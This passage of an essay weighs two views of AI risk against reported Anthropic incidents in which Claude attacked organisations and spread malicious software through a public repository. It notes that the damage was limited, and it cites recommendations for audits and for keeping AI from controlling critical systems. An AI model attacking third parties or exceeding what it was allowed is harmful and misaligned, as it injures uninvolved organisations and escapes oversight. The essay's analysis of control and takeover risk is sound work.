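Anthropic's incidents give some evidence for each side. The organisations that Claude attacked hadn't chosen to use it, so slow adoption didn't protect them, and the first two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. But the public repository removed the malicious software within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms checking new software in isolation. The kind of resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend seems to have limited the damage, though one firm's scanner leaked its login details. However, the model wasn't trying to hide and was nowhere near having a decisive strategic advantage, and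 ordinary defences could fail against a system that had one.

Until such a system exists, the two sides can agree on much. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) recommends independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. A company would have reason to do both whether it worried more about its model's motives or its own mistakes.
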